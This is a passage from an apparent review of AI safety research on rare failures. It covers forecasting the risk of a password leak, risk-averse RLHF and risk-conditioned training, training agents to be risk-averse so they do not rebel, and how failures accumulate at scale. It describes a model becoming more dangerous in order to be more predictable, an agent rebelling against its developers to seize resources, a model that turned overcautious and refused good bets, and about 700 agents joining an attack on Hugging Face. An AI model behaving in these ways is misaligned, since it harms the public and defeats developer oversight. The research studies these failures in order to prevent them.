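This training loss is symmetric, even though a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The stated reason is that a developer can add a safety margin to an accurate forecast but can't rely on the margin in a forecast that is too high by an unpredictable amount.

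The loss also gives the model the wrong objective, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method prevents this by applying the training signal from a prompt only when it would lower that prompt's risk.

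The main language-model experiment used a game in which the model must not reveal a password. Each test set had 44 prompts, and the most dangerous kind made up 0.32% of all prompts, so about 87% of test sets would contain none. On passwords not seen in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training directly for lower risk and correcting the forecast afterwards each cut it by a factor of less than 6.

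In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid with occasional traps. Forecast training cut the error by a factor of 14, and training directly for a higher reward cut it by a factor of 15. When each method also corrected its forecasts afterwards, the factors were 52 for forecast training and 26 for reward training.

In the password game, both forecast training and direct training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the model had also become much safer on these prompts. In a version intended to change the model as little as possible, the error fell by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. That version is closer to what a developer would want to measure a model's risk without substantially changing it.

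The risk score covered only the first token of the answer, so a model could have learned to leak the password in later tokens. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer answers from a larger version of the model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and most of the prompts were artificial.

### Training on the worst answers

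To avoid averaging over all answers, a developer can train on only the worst ones. Risk-Averse RLHF, a 2024 method by Chaudhary and colleagues, samples several answers to each prompt, ranks them by reward and updates the model using the lowest-scoring ones. The goal is to raise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the reward, which is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of answers. For example, $\alpha=0.1$ means the worst 10%.

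Each model trained this way has one fixed level of caution. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a medical service could choose a smaller value than a creative-writing app. A small network turns $\alpha$ into a blend of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. This adds about 1% to the model's size. They trained the model at five values from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between. The table shows the average score over the worst 20% and worst 80% of answers. Higher scores are better.

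| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive film reviews, worst 20% | Positive film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk level stated in the prompt only | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 2024 method, $\alpha=0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 2024 method, $\alpha=0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

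On film reviews, averaging over nearly all the answers during training gave a high score over the worst 80% but left the worst 20% below the untrained model. This result is only suggestive, since film-review scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. On harmlessness, the model trained only on the worst 10% did almost as well as the adjustable model at both levels, so a developer who cares mainly about harm would gain little from the adjustable model.

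These experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters, although Liu and colleagues also tested models of up to 8 billion. Automated reward models did most of the scoring, so the results depend on how accurately those models identify harm.

Averaging over the worst 10% of answers also gives little weight to a rare catastrophe. Suppose one answer in a million is catastrophic and lowers the score by 1,000 points. The average over the worst 10% falls by only 0.01. Setting $\alpha$ to one in a million would focus the average on that answer, but the training formula divides by $\alpha$, so it would multiply the penalty by a million. Almost no batch of samples would contain the failure. Penalizing risk at $1/\tau$ has the same problem. The method also averages over prompts after finding the worst answers to each one, so a dangerous prompt can have little effect on the result when most prompts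 are safe.

### Making the agent averse to risk

Another proposal aims to limit the damage in case training gives an agent the wrong objective. An agent that wants as many resources as possible might rebel against its developers for a small chance of an enormous gain. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that a risk-averse agent would be more willing to accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating.

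Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models towards constant absolute risk aversion. An agent of this kind values a gamble $X$ as highly as a certain payment of

$$\mathrm{CE}(X)=-\frac1r\ln E\left[e^{-rX}\right],$$

which has the same form as the best forecast under the linex loss. They set $r$ to 0.01 per dollar. A coin toss for \$100 is then worth about \$38. A coin toss for any amount, however large, is worth at most $100\ln2$, or about \$69, and a 1% chance of any amount is worth about \$1. So a payment of a few dollars could outbid a 1% chance of taking over the world's wealth.

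Dhoot and colleagues described this character in a short document, with first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse". They gave the document to a frozen copy of each model, then trained the model, without the document, to answer as that copy would. The training prompts covered open-ended decisions but not the multiple-choice gambles used for testing. The comparison methods trained models directly on such gambles.

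The researchers tested two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. When they changed the form of the test, for instance by replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice about 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the comparison methods. On the Gemma models, the comparison methods did as well or better.

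The Qwen figures come from the best of twelve versions, so they overstate the method's typical effect. On average, the Qwen models absorbed the character much less well than the Gemma models. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down good bets near the point where the choice should change. After training, all four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, but their general knowledge hardly changed.

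The tests asked models about hypothetical gambles, and their answers are weak evidence of what a capable agent would do given a real opportunity to rebel. Risk aversion also helps only if cooperation is safer for the agent. An agent that expects to lose everything by cooperating might find rebellion less risky. The aversion concerns the agent's own resources, so it gives an agent with nothing to lose no reason to avoid harming other people.

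### Whether rare failures dominate at scale

Großmann agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but argues that near-perfect alignment may still not be good enough, for three reasons. Even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. One failure can spread, for instance if an AI system can copy itself. And competition may favour systems that gain an advantage by behaving badly.

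The accumulation of failures is, by itself, the weakest of these reasons. Suppose a service answers a billion questions a day and fails once in a million, or 1,000 times a day. If each failure does 100 units of harm and each good answer provides 0.01 units of benefit, the daily harm is 100,000 units and the daily benefit is about 10 million. With ten times as many users, both would be ten times larger, so the ratio of benefit to harm would stay the same as long as people can recover from each failure.

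The balance changes when a single failure can permanently harm everyone. If each answer had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing such a failure, the same service would have a 31% chance of causing one within a year.

Spreading matters because its effect can rise abruptly. If each failure causes $m$ further failures on average, the expected total from one initial failure is

$$1+m+m^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-m}$$

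when $m$ is below 1. That is 2 failures at $m=0.5$ and 10 at $m=0.9$, and there is no limit once $m$ reaches 1. A developer with $m=0.9$ would gain more by reducing it to 0.5, which cuts the total to a fifth, than by halving the number of initial failures.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that copies of an AI system can fail together. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A calculation that treated each agent as an independent risk would have made an attack on that scale look practically impossible.

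Approximate alignment is therefore easiest to defend where people notice failures quickly and can reverse and contain them. Those conditions depend on the system's permissions as well as its training. A coding assistant that deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 tasks does little harm if the company has backups. If the assistant is also allowed to delete the backups, the same error rate could lead to permanent damage.
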